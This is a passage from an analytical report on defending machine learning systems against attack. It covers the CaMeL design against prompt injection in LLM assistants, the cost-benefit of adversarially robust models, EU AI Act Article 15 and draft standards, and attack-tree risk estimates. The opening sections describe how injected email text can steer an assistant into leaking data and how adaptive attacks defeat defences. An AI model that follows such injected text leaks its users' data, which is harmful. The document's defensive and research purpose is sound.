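If nobody can make the model reliable, designers can plan for its failure. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and another developer: a model processing text from someone should have no more rights than that person. Under this rule, Copilot could not read internal files while processing an outsider's email. This would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also prevent Copilot from comparing a supplier's offer with the internal budget at an employee's request.

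In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and others at Google and ETH Zurich published a more flexible design called CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"). It builds on Willison's idea of using two language models, one that plans and acts and one that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL works and proposes an extension to it.

The first model, called privileged, sees the user's request but no untrusted data. It writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The second model, called quarantined, reads emails and documents but can't use any tools. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, carries out the plan and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each use of a tool, such as sending an email, the interpreter checks these labels against written rules and allows or refuses the action.

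For example, an employee might ask the assistant to send a confidential report to the address in a client's latest message. The privileged model writes a plan to find the message, extract the address and send the report. If an attacker has planted text in the message, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. That model can't add steps to the plan, such as searching the employee's other files, but the wrong address would be enough to leak the report. The interpreter therefore checks whether the owner of the address is allowed to read the report, and refuses to send it if not.

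This restores part of the protection of a parameterised query. CaMeL fixes the plan before the untrusted text arrives, just as a parameterised query fixes the database command before the user's text fills the blanks. However, a harmless plan can still do damage if an attacker chooses one of its values, so CaMeL also needs the labels and rules.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for assistants that use tools, and completed a comparable share of the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the drop in completed tasks as "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models improve at planning and writing code. It also applies CaMeL to systems of several assistants working together, and treats injected text that reaches any of them through a tool as untrusted.

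A low attack rate on AgentDojo is weak evidence by itself. Another defence, MetaSecAlign, let only 2% of the benchmark's standard attacks succeed, but Nasr and colleagues raised this to 96% with an adapted attack. CaMeL was not among the 12 defences they tested. The better reason to trust CaMeL is that its protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack. An attacker who completely fools the quarantined model still has to get past the interpreter, which is ordinary software that people can inspect.

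CaMeL's protection depends on its rules. Rules that are too strict make the assistant refuse legitimate work, such as sending a report to a client's new address, while data can leak through a permitted action if the rules are too loose. Someone also has to identify every way data can leave the system, because an overlooked one would weaken CaMeL much as the approved address weakened Copilot's network rule.

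CaMeL checks each action separately, so a series of permitted actions might together do something nobody intended. *CaMeLoT* checks plans in advance using temporal logic, a formal way of stating what must happen before or after something else. CaMeL's design also fits some tasks poorly. If an employee asks the assistant to do whatever a client's email requests, the privileged model can't plan the steps without reading the email.

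The design also does little against attacks that change only the content of an answer. In the CV example, the plan calls the quarantined model to score the CV, and hidden text causes it to return a high score. The interpreter would not block this score, because the plan has not changed and no private data leaves the system. An employer who used CaMeL to screen applicants would still need a person to read the CVs, or some other check on the scores.

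## The argument that most organisations do not need robust models

An employer that uses a model to score CVs could try to make the model robust, meaning able to resist adversarial examples. Raff and colleagues argue that this would be a poor use of money for most organisations. Robust models are less accurate on normal inputs and more expensive to train. Most organisations are unlikely to face an evasion attack, and those that might can usually lower the risk more cheaply with non-AI mitigations. Few organisations could build a robust model anyway. The paper cites a survey of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to the task.

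### The break-even point

Raff and colleagues compare what the errors of an ordinary model and a robust one cost on average. The ordinary model has an accuracy of A on normal inputs. A share p of all inputs are attacks, and every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. An ordinary error costs c_n and a successful attack costs c_a. The average cost per prediction is then

(1 − p) × (1 − A) × c_n + p × c_a.

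The robust model is less accurate by z. The text of the paper describes it as stopping every attack, but in the formula it fails on attacks as often as on normal inputs. Its average cost is

(1 − p) × (1 − A + z) × c_n + p × (1 − A + z) × c_a.

The robust model is cheaper if

p × (A − z) × c_a > (1 − p) × z × c_n.

The left side is what the organisation saves because more attacks fail, and the right side is the cost of the additional ordinary errors. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

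z < p × c_a × A / (p × c_a + (1 − p) × c_n).

Equation 2 in the paper should be equivalent, but one term is missing a factor of z. The rule the paper then gives for equal costs, z < p × A, is correct.

For a model with an accuracy of 95%, the formula gives these limits:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of a successful attack, compared with an ordinary error | Largest accuracy loss worth accepting |
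|---|---|---|
| 1% | The same | 0.95 points |
| 1% | 100 times | 48 points |
| 0.01% | 100 times | 0.94 points |

In the second row, a robust model could be wrong more than half the time and still be the cheaper choice. The first and third rows are almost the same because, when attacks are rare, the result depends mainly on p multiplied by c_a. An organisation therefore can't dismiss evasion just because attacks are rare.

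Raff and colleagues base their advice against robust models on the assumption that a successful attack costs as much as an ordinary error, but they acknowledge that this is unrealistic. A bank that wrongly approves a loan to an honest customer may get its money back, but it probably won't if a fraudster tricks the model and moves the money abroad. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, which could make a robust model worthwhile.

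### The cost of training

Raff and colleagues next add the extra cost of training a robust model, D. Their equation has a minus sign where it needs a plus, and it adds a one-off cost to a cost per prediction. With both problems corrected, a robust model pays for itself over N predictions if

N × [p × (A − z) × c_a − (1 − p) × z × c_n] > D.

Suppose an ordinary error costs 10 cents, a successful attack costs $10, and one input in 10,000 is an attack. A robust model that lowers accuracy from 95% to 94.5% would then save about $445 per million predictions. Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. If ordinary training costs $1,000 and robust training costs 100 times as much, the robust model has to make about 222 million predictions to recover the extra cost. A service that makes 10 million predictions a year would need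 22 years, while one that makes a billion would need less than three months.

The factor of 100 seems high for adversarial training alone. If training uses a ten-step attack, each update takes about 11 gradient calculations instead of one. A larger factor would have to come from something else, such as a bigger network or more data. At 11 times the cost, the model in the example would recover the difference after about 22 million predictions. But an organisation that retrains every quarter pays the extra cost four times a year.

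### Which attacks they consider realistic

Raff and colleagues also classify attacks by type and what the attacker knows. Besides evasion and poisoning, they include inversion, in which the attacker extracts training data or copies the model. For an average company, they consider poisoning unrealistic or impractical, and think existing techniques can deal with most inversion attacks. They call only black-box and grey-box evasion "realistic", which they define to mean that a robust model would be an important defence.

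This fits poorly with their general advice, which holds for evasion only if p × c_a is small. Their classification does not establish that it is. They rate p as low for black-box attacks and medium for grey-box attacks, and c_a as anything from low to high. They inferred these ratings from the scenarios and their own judgement, not from measurements.

Under this argument, white-box evasion is impractical because an attacker with that much access usually has easier options. Someone who can secretly alter a medical scan, for example, could change the patient's record instead. If someone steals a model, its robustness is only a second line of defence, behind the security that should have prevented the theft. This is reasonable for a model on a private server, but attackers could get Magika, which Google published, and Cylance's model, which came with the product, without breaking in.

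Proponents of this argument cite a test in which at most 33% of grey-box attacks succeeded, compared with 100% of white-box attacks. But a low success rate can mean that the tester used too few substitute models, as Nasr and colleagues found with Magika.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

The best current figures for z come from image classifiers. Papers on robust models usually report accuracy with and without an attack, but rarely how accurate an ordinary model would have been. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examines all 186 models in RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, and compares nearly every one with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design.

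| Test images and limit on the attack | Average accuracy loss on normal images | Most robust model, normal images | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 of 255 brightness steps per pixel | 7.6 points | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, total distance of 0.5 | 3.5 points | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 of 255 steps per pixel | 17.5 points | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, 4 of 255 steps per pixel | 8.5 points | 78.8% | 62.1% |

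CIFAR-100 has 100 categories of small photographs, while CIFAR-10 has ten. For about half the models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary version of the same design and used a related design instead. Counting only exact matches, the average losses in accuracy range from 4 to 14 points. The robust model was more accurate in only two comparisons, both times by less than half a point.

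The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models has narrowed. On ImageNet, the average robust model published in 2019 was 25 points less accurate than the best ordinary model that year. By 2024, the gap was less than 14 points. The ranking contains no models newer than 2024, so the current gap may be smaller.

Developers can also choose how much accuracy to give up for robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a training method with an adjustable setting that trades accuracy on normal images for accuracy under attack. An organisation with a small p × c_a could choose a setting that preserves more accuracy on normal images, though it would get less protection.

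Even the most robust models fail on many attacks, more often than the formula by Raff and colleagues assumes. If R is the share of attacks that the robust model withstands, the condition becomes

p × R × c_a > (1 − p) × z × c_n.

The average robust ImageNet model loses 8.5 points of accuracy on unattacked images and withstands the test attack on 46.7% of images. With these values, if a successful attack is as harmful as an ordinary error, the model is worth using only when more than 15% of inputs are attacks. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm, the threshold falls to one attack in 550 inputs, and at 1,000 times the harm it falls to one in 5,500.

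These thresholds are only a rough guide for other kinds of data. Adversarial training on ten-byte changes lowered Magika's accuracy by two points, much less than the average drop on ImageNet. There are few comparable figures for security products. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only 5% tested malware, phishing or intrusion detection (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*).

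### How often attackers use evasion

Apruzzese and colleagues also provide one of the few measurements from which p can be estimated. In July 2022, a commercial phishing detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and could not confidently classify 9,174 of them. The researchers examined 4,600 of these and found 100 that appeared adversarial.

The most common trick was to change the style of the company's name, which appeared on 25 pages. Blurred logos appeared on 23, and some pages had no logo. The researchers couldn't rule out that some attackers had used gradients, but simple image editing would have been enough.

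If the other uncertain pages contained the same proportion of adversarial pages, there were about 200 that month. If "hundreds of thousands" means between 200,000 and a million, p was between one in 5,000 and one in 1,000. It could be higher, since the search covered only uncertain pages. By the ImageNet thresholds, a robust model would be worth using if missing an adversarial page were 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary error, but not if it were 100 times as bad.

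However, a model trained to resist tiny changes to each pixel may be no better at recognising a cropped or missing logo. The 46.7% figure does not measure performance on such pages. If R is much lower for the tricks that phishers actually use, standard adversarial training is a bad investment even for a company that phishers attack every day. This supports the position of Raff and colleagues more strongly than the rarity of attacks does.

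A missed page also does no harm if the visitor recognises it as fake. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed pages that had evaded a commercial detector to 126 people who hadn't been told the study was about phishing. Most participants recognised the poorly made pages, but some of the better ones deceived nearly everyone, including IT experts. The average harm from a missed page therefore depends heavily on how many are well made. The paper also mentions a security company with more than 9,000 "evasions" in one month, which appear to be the 9,174 uncertain pages from July 2022. Most of those probably weren't adversarial.

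Attackers can fool such detectors quickly. In a 2021 competition that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but evaded seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page and every detector. One of these teams was a single person, who finished on the 12th day after 608 queries. The winning team of two used 320 queries but took 42 days, partly because they waited to see how others did. *Raze to the Ground* (2023) reports an automated attack that completely evaded a set of research detectors with 30 queries.

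Attacks on network intrusion detectors, which look for hostile traffic, may be less practical. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues this particularly for models that change over time. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders normally can't query these systems and that the features of network traffic constrain each other. It argues that most defences against gradient attacks in this field take considerable resources and bring little benefit. But it also notes that attackers can change their traffic without any knowledge of the model, so evasion can occur without gradient attacks.

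Broader surveys do not count evasion separately. In IBM's (2025) study of data breaches, 13% of organisations reported a breach of an AI model or application, and another 8% did not know whether they had had one. The share rose to 21% in the 2026 edition, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. *IBM's More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* reports that all 602 organisations in the 2026 study had experienced a breach, so 21% is not the share among organisations in general. The figure also includes other attacks, such as prompt injection and model inversion. *ASIS International's Global Data Breach Costs Drop*, which summarises the 2025 edition, describes evasion attacks as rare but potentially very damaging.

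According to IBM, 97% of organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls for AI in 2025, and 92% did in 2026. It is unclear how far this supports the view that companies should start with ordinary security, because the published summaries don't give the figure for organisations without such a breach. If nearly all of them lacked the controls too, the percentages are no evidence that the controls prevent breaches.

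### How far cheaper controls change the result

Raff and colleagues suggest several non-AI mitigations against evasion. An organisation can restrict who gets a prediction, for example by requiring a credit card or a cryptographic key. It can add hand-written rules, or retrain the model regularly so that old attacks stop working. It can also have people check a random sample of predictions.

Raff and colleagues suggest non-AI mitigations for published attacks. In one attack, researchers printed a pattern to wear on a hat so that a face recognition system would not identify the wearer. Raff and colleagues reply that a person could crop the pattern out of the picture, and that wearing it would attract attention. In another, a sound played while someone speaks makes a voice check accept the wrong person. They suggest that a bank could also require calls to come from a registered phone number.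 These suggestions are plausible, but the paper does not measure how many attacks they would stop or what they would cost, so it does not show that they are cheaper than a robust model.

The break-even condition shows how much a good control could matter. Suppose that later checks let through a share w of the attacks that fool the model. The benefit of a robust model shrinks by the same factor, and the condition becomes

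w × p × R × c_a > (1 − p) × z × c_n.

In the SLIFER tests, the full pipeline missed 14% of the altered files that fooled its main model. If w is 14% and a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the ImageNet threshold rises from one attack in 550 inputs to about one in 78. This assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the later checks, and that those checks do not also correct the robust model's extra ordinary errors.

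Apruzzese and colleagues, including a co-author from Facebook's parent company Meta, describe how Facebook's defence against spam puts most of its controls before the content classifier. It first checks whether a program is posting automatically, whether the account is genuine and whether it behaves like a normal user. It then examines the post itself. Spammers usually can't tell which check blocked them, so it is harder for them to defeat the checks one at a time, as Aim's researchers apparently did with Copilot's. The paper gives no success rates for these checks.

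Random checks help an organisation estimate p. If reviewers examine n random predictions and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. Showing that p is below one in 550 takes 1,650 checks, or 55 hours at two minutes each. Showing that it is below one in 5,500 takes 550 hours. The result holds only if the reviewers can recognise attacks, and only for the period they sampled.

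Retraining is less dependable. An attack developed at the start of a quarter may work for three months, and it may still work on the next version if the two models have learned similar features. The Magika tests showed that separately trained models can have a lot in common.

### Why a low attack rate may not last

How often attackers use evasion depends partly on how easily they can get in by other means. Malware authors, for example, can use the packing tools that Raff and colleagues mention. In a 2022 discussion quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why his company should prioritise adversarial examples when many more common attacks already got past detection. But if defenders learn to stop the common attacks, criminals have more reason to try evasion.

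An attacker can also spread the cost of developing an attack over many uses. If it costs F to develop, u each time the attacker uses it, and works k times before defenders block it, the cost per success is

F/k + u.

Suppose an evasion attack costs $6,000 to develop and almost nothing to use. If another method costs $20 per success, evasion is cheaper after 300 successes. If better ordinary security raises the cost of the other method to $60, evasion is cheaper after 100 successes. Adding text from one game helped hundreds of malicious files get past Cylance's model, so an attack that works this often is realistic.

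Defenders can keep k low by recognising attacks that look alike. For example, a signature for the added game text could have blocked the attack on Cylance until the attackers found other text. Berlin said that the expensive part for a criminal was building a tool that produces many different attacks without an obvious common trace, not finding an adversarial example. Recognising similar attacks does not protect the first victims, because defenders must have seen an attack before they can recognise others like it.

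An organisation that waits until attacks become common may also respond too late. Attacks could increase quickly once someone shares a working tool, whereas building a robust model takes time. Raff and colleagues concede that if a company improves only its standard security and its model's accuracy, evasion will eventually become the "lowest-effort attack vector". They recommend that companies at least include robustness in their long-term plans.

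### The organisations they exempt

Raff and colleagues exempt governments and their suppliers from their advice, since these may face other states with the resources to try many methods at once. They also exempt banks and other organisations where a successful attack would be very profitable, and companies that supply models for other companies' products. They tell all these organisations to assess the risks of their models, make the most exposed ones more robust and reduce the remaining risk by other means. In their case studies, they found robust models most useful after a data theft or when customers receive a copy of the model.

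These exceptions cover a small share of organisations but probably a much larger share of the decisions that attackers care about. One email provider or bank can process more hostile inputs than thousands of small firms. Many small firms buy their spam filters, malware scanners and fraud detectors from suppliers, so they benefit if those suppliers make their models robust, without training anything themselves. Otherwise, a small firm can add its own checks or choose another product, but it usually can't retrain the model it bought.

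## Article 15 of the EU AI Act and the risk assessment it requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including CV scoring. Article 15 will soon require these systems to be accurate, robust and secure, which includes protection against evasion. The duty falls mainly on the provider, the organisation that puts a system on the market under its own name. Organisations that use the system are called deployers. Raff and colleagues treat protection against evasion as an investment that a company can decline if it costs more than it saves. Providers of high-risk systems will not have that choice, but it is less clear how much of the protection has to be in the model itself.

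### What Article 15(5) requires

The Act uses "robustness" in Article 15(4) to cover unintended errors and faults, and "cybersecurity" in Article 15(5) to cover deliberate manipulation. Evasion attacks therefore fall under cybersecurity, although machine learning researchers usually discuss them as a robustness problem, as Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

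Under Article 15(5), a high-risk system must be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The technical solutions used to achieve this must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. "Where appropriate", they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control AI-specific attacks. The listed attacks include adversarial examples and model evasion, poisoning, and attacks on confidentiality.

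A more robust model mainly helps with prevention. Query monitoring can detect an attack, suspending an account responds to one, and a sandbox or a cap on transactions limits the damage. A provider could therefore take many of the measures on this list without changing the model.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits evasion a little awkwardly. A job applicant is allowed to upload a CV, and hiding text in it breaks no access rule, but the applicant has no permission to manipulate the score. Excluding such people from the phrase would also leave the explicit mention of evasion with little effect.

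Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, which include software for recruitment, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. It also lists remote biometric identification, which differs from a login check that confirms one claimed identity. Ordinary spam filters and malware scanners are not on the list.

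### When the duty applies

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The Omnibus also removed AI in machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026).

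Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that lawmakers wanted to allow for late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. They chose fixed dates, so the rules will apply even if the standards are not ready. A system on the market before the applicable date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply regardless.

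This exemption could weaken protection against evasion. An older system stays exempt as long as its design does not change significantly, while attackers keep adapting. If regulators treated retraining against a new attack as a significant change, a provider would have a reason not to retrain.

### A duty on the system or on each model

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an analysis of the cybersecurity requirement while the Act was still a proposal. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023) interprets the requirement as applying to the AI system as a whole and not directly to the models inside it. The provider should assess the security risks of the system's design and choose measures against them, combining proven security practices with AI-specific controls, and has to do this continuously. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, recommends a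 similar combination, with a third layer of sector-specific controls.

The Centre acknowledges that methods for securing models have limits. It concludes that a system can still comply if measures elsewhere in the system effectively reduce its risks, but warns that some high-risk systems based on emerging technologies may be unable to comply. David C later gave a similar warning about language models.

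Nolte and colleagues agree that the Act regulates systems, but they think a provider has to assess each component individually and then combine the results. They base this on Article 15(5), which mentions training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model separately. The two readings are compatible if a weak component is acceptable when the rest of the system makes up for it.

Combining component results is difficult, however. The simulated car stopped at every altered sign until the researchers redesigned the attack around the car's braking distance, and OBELISK's early exit let attackers skip its third layer. Averaging the component scores would not have predicted either result. Nolte and colleagues recognise that technical solutions can depend on each other, and suggest formally describing how a whole system is evaluated.

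### Whether non-AI mitigations can be enough

If the Joint Research Centre is right, a provider can sometimes leave the model as it is. The words "where appropriate" in Article 15 support this, as does Article 9, which requires continuous risk management but allows acceptable risk to remain. A provider that never considered evasion could hardly rely on either provision, because the Act names evasion.

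The provider would have to show that its other controls work when someone deliberately tries to fool the model. For example, the provider of software that ranks CVs and shortlists the best 50 might argue that hidden text does little harm because a recruiter reads every shortlisted CV. To support this, it would need to test recruiters with CVs designed to get past both them and the model.

Human review might not be enough even if recruiters catch every manipulated CV. If ten manipulated CVs take ten of the 50 places and the recruiter rejects them all, ten honest applicants have still lost their chance. Filling each empty place with the next applicant on the list could fix this, but the provider would only discover the need for this rule by looking at the harm to applicants as well as the final hiring decision.

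The recruiters also work for the deployer, not the provider. Article 26 requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use a system according to its instructions, which include the cybersecurity measures. A provider that relies on human review would have to include it in the instructions, and any risk estimate would hold only for deployers that follow them.

It is also unclear whether human review counts towards Article 15(5), which refers only to technical solutions. Nolte and colleagues point out that Article 15(4) requires both technical and organisational measures against accidents, and that other EU laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, require both for security. Signatures, query limits and sandboxes are technical, so a provider can rely on them either way. A provider that relied only on staff reviews or in-person registration would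 probably be in a weaker position.

Nolte and colleagues suggest identifying AI-specific vulnerabilities by asking whether they would disappear if rules written by people replaced the model. In the EchoLeak case, Copilot would no longer follow instructions in an email, but the mistake in the list of approved addresses would remain. The test is harder to apply to Magika, Gmail's file-type classifier. Replacing it with hand-written rules would stop gradient-based attacks, but attackers can fool such rules too, and a malicious PDF could still reach the wrong scanner.

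### What the legal terms leave open

Nolte and colleagues criticise several other parts of Article 15. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" against accidents but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the standard for attacks is slightly lower, perhaps because a provider has less control over attackers than over its own errors. The Act also requires "consistent" performance and measures against "model flaws" without defining either term.

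The split between accidents and attacks conflicts with the EU's Cybersecurity Act, whose definition of a cyberthreat covers both. The conflict matters because a certificate under that law can serve as evidence of compliance with Article 15.

Measuring robustness is another problem. Researchers often express it as the difference between a model's accuracy with and without an attack. By this measure, a model that falls from 60% to 55% is more robust than one that falls from 95% to 80%, even though the second is more accurate both with and without the attack. Nolte and colleagues note that the choice of accuracy metric can also make a model look more robust, and they want standards and Commission guidelines to specify how providers should measure robustness.

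### The draft European standard

Providers can follow harmonised standards, which turn the Act's general requirements into detailed ones. A provider that complies with such a standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that this presumption applies only once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards for the Act by 30 April 2025.

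CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), the standard for Article 15(5), is still a draft. The German standards body DIN (2026) took comments on it until 15 July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC plans to publish the final version on 12 January 2027. The draft does not yet give a presumption of conformity, and its text can still change.

The draft has a separate clause on adversarial attacks and model evasion, which covers preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling them. Its clause on testing includes parts on selecting relevant attacks, designing the tests and stating what the attacker is assumed to know. Other parts cover combined tests, red teams and acceptance criteria.

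The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. This definition covers the few changed bytes that fooled Magika, but not the game text that got malware past Cylance, because the attacker could add as much text as they liked. The separate definition of model evasion covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. A provider that tested only small changes would miss many of the attacks in this broader definition.

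Two passages in the draft help a provider that wants to use non-AI mitigations. One defines a control as a technical or organisational measure that limits the consequences of an attack. The other allows alternative measures if a particular technique is "not reasonably attainable" and the provider can justify the alternative in its technical documentation. This second passage seems narrower than the Joint Research Centre's view, because a provider that could reasonably make its model more robust might not qualify merely by showing that another control is cheaper.

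The draft does not cover conventional cybersecurity, although it states that this remains necessary. A provider that relies on logins and network rules would therefore need other standards, or its own tests, to show that these controls are sound. The draft also states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, and it does not guarantee protection against every attack.

*The risk of unreliable standards* criticises the Act's reliance on standardisation and argues that the Act made little use of ENISA's work on the risks of AI. In November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). DIN charges at least €149.80 for a copy of the cybersecurity draft.

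### ETSI EN 304 223

Another European body, ETSI, has already published a security standard for AI, EN 304 223. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026) dates it to 15 January 2026. The standard's 13 principles cover the life of a system from design to retirement, and it applies to systems that use deep neural networks. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act standards, so following ETSI's standard does not by itself create a presumption of conformity.

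The ETSI standard gives evasion less prominence than prEN 18282 does, at least in published summaries. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) lists data poisoning, model obfuscation and indirect prompt injection among the risks it addresses, but not adversarial examples. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* gives a similar list. Evasion could still come under a general duty to assess threats. UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI* reports that the principles in ETSI's earlier specification, on which the standard builds, included evaluating threats and managing risks. The protection this gives a system in practice would depend on whether its developers consider evasion when they list the threats.

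ETSI is also preparing a specification for assessing conformity with EN 304 223. Until the specification is ready, two companies that claim to follow the standard may have tested very different things.

### Attack trees for evasion

An attack tree is one way to carry out the risk assessment. The attacker's goal is at the top, with the different ways of reaching it as branches below. Each branch consists of steps, and the analyst estimates how likely each step is to succeed. If an attacker has to complete every step in a branch and the steps are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If either of two independent branches is enough, the probability of success is

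1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂),

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of the two branches.

*Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (Yamaguchi and Aoki, 2023) adapts attack tree analysis to machine learning. Analysts first make a table of known methods for creating adversarial examples, noting, for instance, whether each is physical or digital and what the attacker must know. They then describe attack scenarios that use these methods, and join the scenarios into a tree.

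Each scenario has a machine learning part and a conventional part. In one scenario for road signs, the attacker has to obtain information about the model, create stickers that fool it and put them on the sign. The probability of a scenario is

max(e × f) × c₁ × c₂ × …

Here e is the model's measured error rate under one attack method, and f, between 0 and 1, reflects how easy that method is to use. The formula takes the highest product, on the assumption that the attacker picks the best method. c₁, c₂ and so on are the probabilities of the conventional steps, such as reaching the sign.

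Yamaguchi and Aoki tried this on three image classifiers, which recognised road signs, pneumonia in chest X-rays and items of clothing. They used 50 test images and 13 attack methods in all. They estimated the attack probabilities at about 5 in 100,000 for the road signs, 1 in 100,000 for the X-rays and 105 in 100,000 for the clothing.

These numbers depend heavily on assumptions. Yamaguchi and Aoki gave each conventional step a probability between 0.01 and 0.1. For a scenario with two such steps, choosing the lower value instead of the higher one for both reduces the result a hundredfold. The figures are therefore poor evidence of how often attacks would succeed in practice, but comparing mitigations under the same assumptions can still be useful. For the clothing classifier, they found:

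| Mitigation | Estimated attack probability, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 105 |
| Adversarial training | 158 |
| Less data for training substitute models | 104 |
| Query access made twice as hard to obtain | 54 |
| Limit on queries per account | 2.8 |
| Adversarial training and query limit | 1.3 |

Adversarial training increased the estimated probability of a successful attack by half. It stopped the white-box attacks and most transfer attacks, but it made one query attack more successful, and query attacks had the most weight in the attack tree. Once a query limit blocked query attacks, adversarial training roughly halved the remaining probability.

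The query limit looks so effective partly because Yamaguchi and Aoki gave each query attack a probability of zero once the limit was below the number of queries it needed. All the query attacks needed more than 50. An attacker with several accounts could continue past the limit, so the tree needs another branch for services where new accounts are easy to open.

Yamaguchi and Aoki also combine the main branches differently from the formula above, weighting each branch by how often they expect attackers to use it and adding the results. This suits estimating the average success of attacks of different kinds, but it gives too low a figure for a determined attacker who can try every route.

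### A worked tree

Suppose an unqualified applicant wants the CV-ranking system to shortlist them. They could steal a recruiter's login and change the ranking, which succeeds with probability 0.02, or they could alter their CV so that the model scores it too highly.

The second route has three steps. The applicant has a 0.5 chance of obtaining a good substitute model. A CV that fools the substitute also fools the real model with probability 0.4. A later check, such as a comparison with the applicant's employment records, misses the manipulation with probability 0.5. The evasion branch therefore succeeds with probability

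0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10.

If the two routes are independent and the applicant tries both, the total is

1 − (0.98 × 0.90) = 0.118.

The provider first introduces security keys for recruiters, which cut the success of credential theft tenfold. It then also halves the transfer success rate.

| | Stolen login | Evasion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.118 |
| Security keys added | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.102 |
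| Transfer success also halved | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.052 |

The security keys almost eliminate the stolen-login route but reduce the total risk by only about a seventh, because most of the risk comes from transfer attacks. Halving transfer success without adding the keys would have reduced the total to 0.069. The order of spending would be different if stolen logins succeeded 20% of the time, so the provider has to estimate both branches before choosing a mitigation.

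The tree multiplies the probabilities of the three steps in the evasion branch, so halving any one of them lowers the total by the same amount, whether or not the change is to the model. The provider could use a privately retrained model to make transfer harder, or improve the check against employment records so that it misses only a quarter of the manipulated CVs. Either change would bring the total to 0.052, so the provider could choose the cheaper one.

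The estimates need to account for the attacker's reactions. If applicants learned how the later check worked and evaded it 90% of the time instead of 50%, the evasion branch would rise from 0.10 to 0.18. The estimated transfer rate may also be too low if the testers used only one substitute model.

Repeated attempts matter even more. An applicant who has a good substitute succeeds with each altered CV with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If they can submit five versions under different names, and the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With the 0.5 chance of obtaining the substitute included, the probability of the evasion branch rises from 0.10 to 0.34. Checking applicants' identities could therefore lower the risk more than halving the transfer rate would, at least against applicants who would otherwise apply several times.

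To judge whether a risk is acceptable, the provider has to consider how serious the harm would be as well as how likely it is. Article 15 does not set a numerical threshold for adequate security. A 5% probability of error might be tolerable if the error puts one extra person on a shortlist, but it would be alarming in a medical device.

### What an auditor can ask for

Someone other than the provider has to be able to check its estimates. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) consider how to audit the robustness of a whole AI system, including its ordinary software and services. Failures can arise from how components interact, so testing the model alone may not be enough to draw conclusions about the system. According to the same paper, a provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide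 annual turnover, whichever is higher.

An audit, as they describe it, starts with a specific claim that identifies the system or component, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions and the criterion for success. A claim that "the system is robust" would be too vague to audit. For the CV-ranking system, a provider might claim that an applicant who has no access to the model and may apply only once gets a manipulated CV onto the shortlist in at most 5% of attempts.

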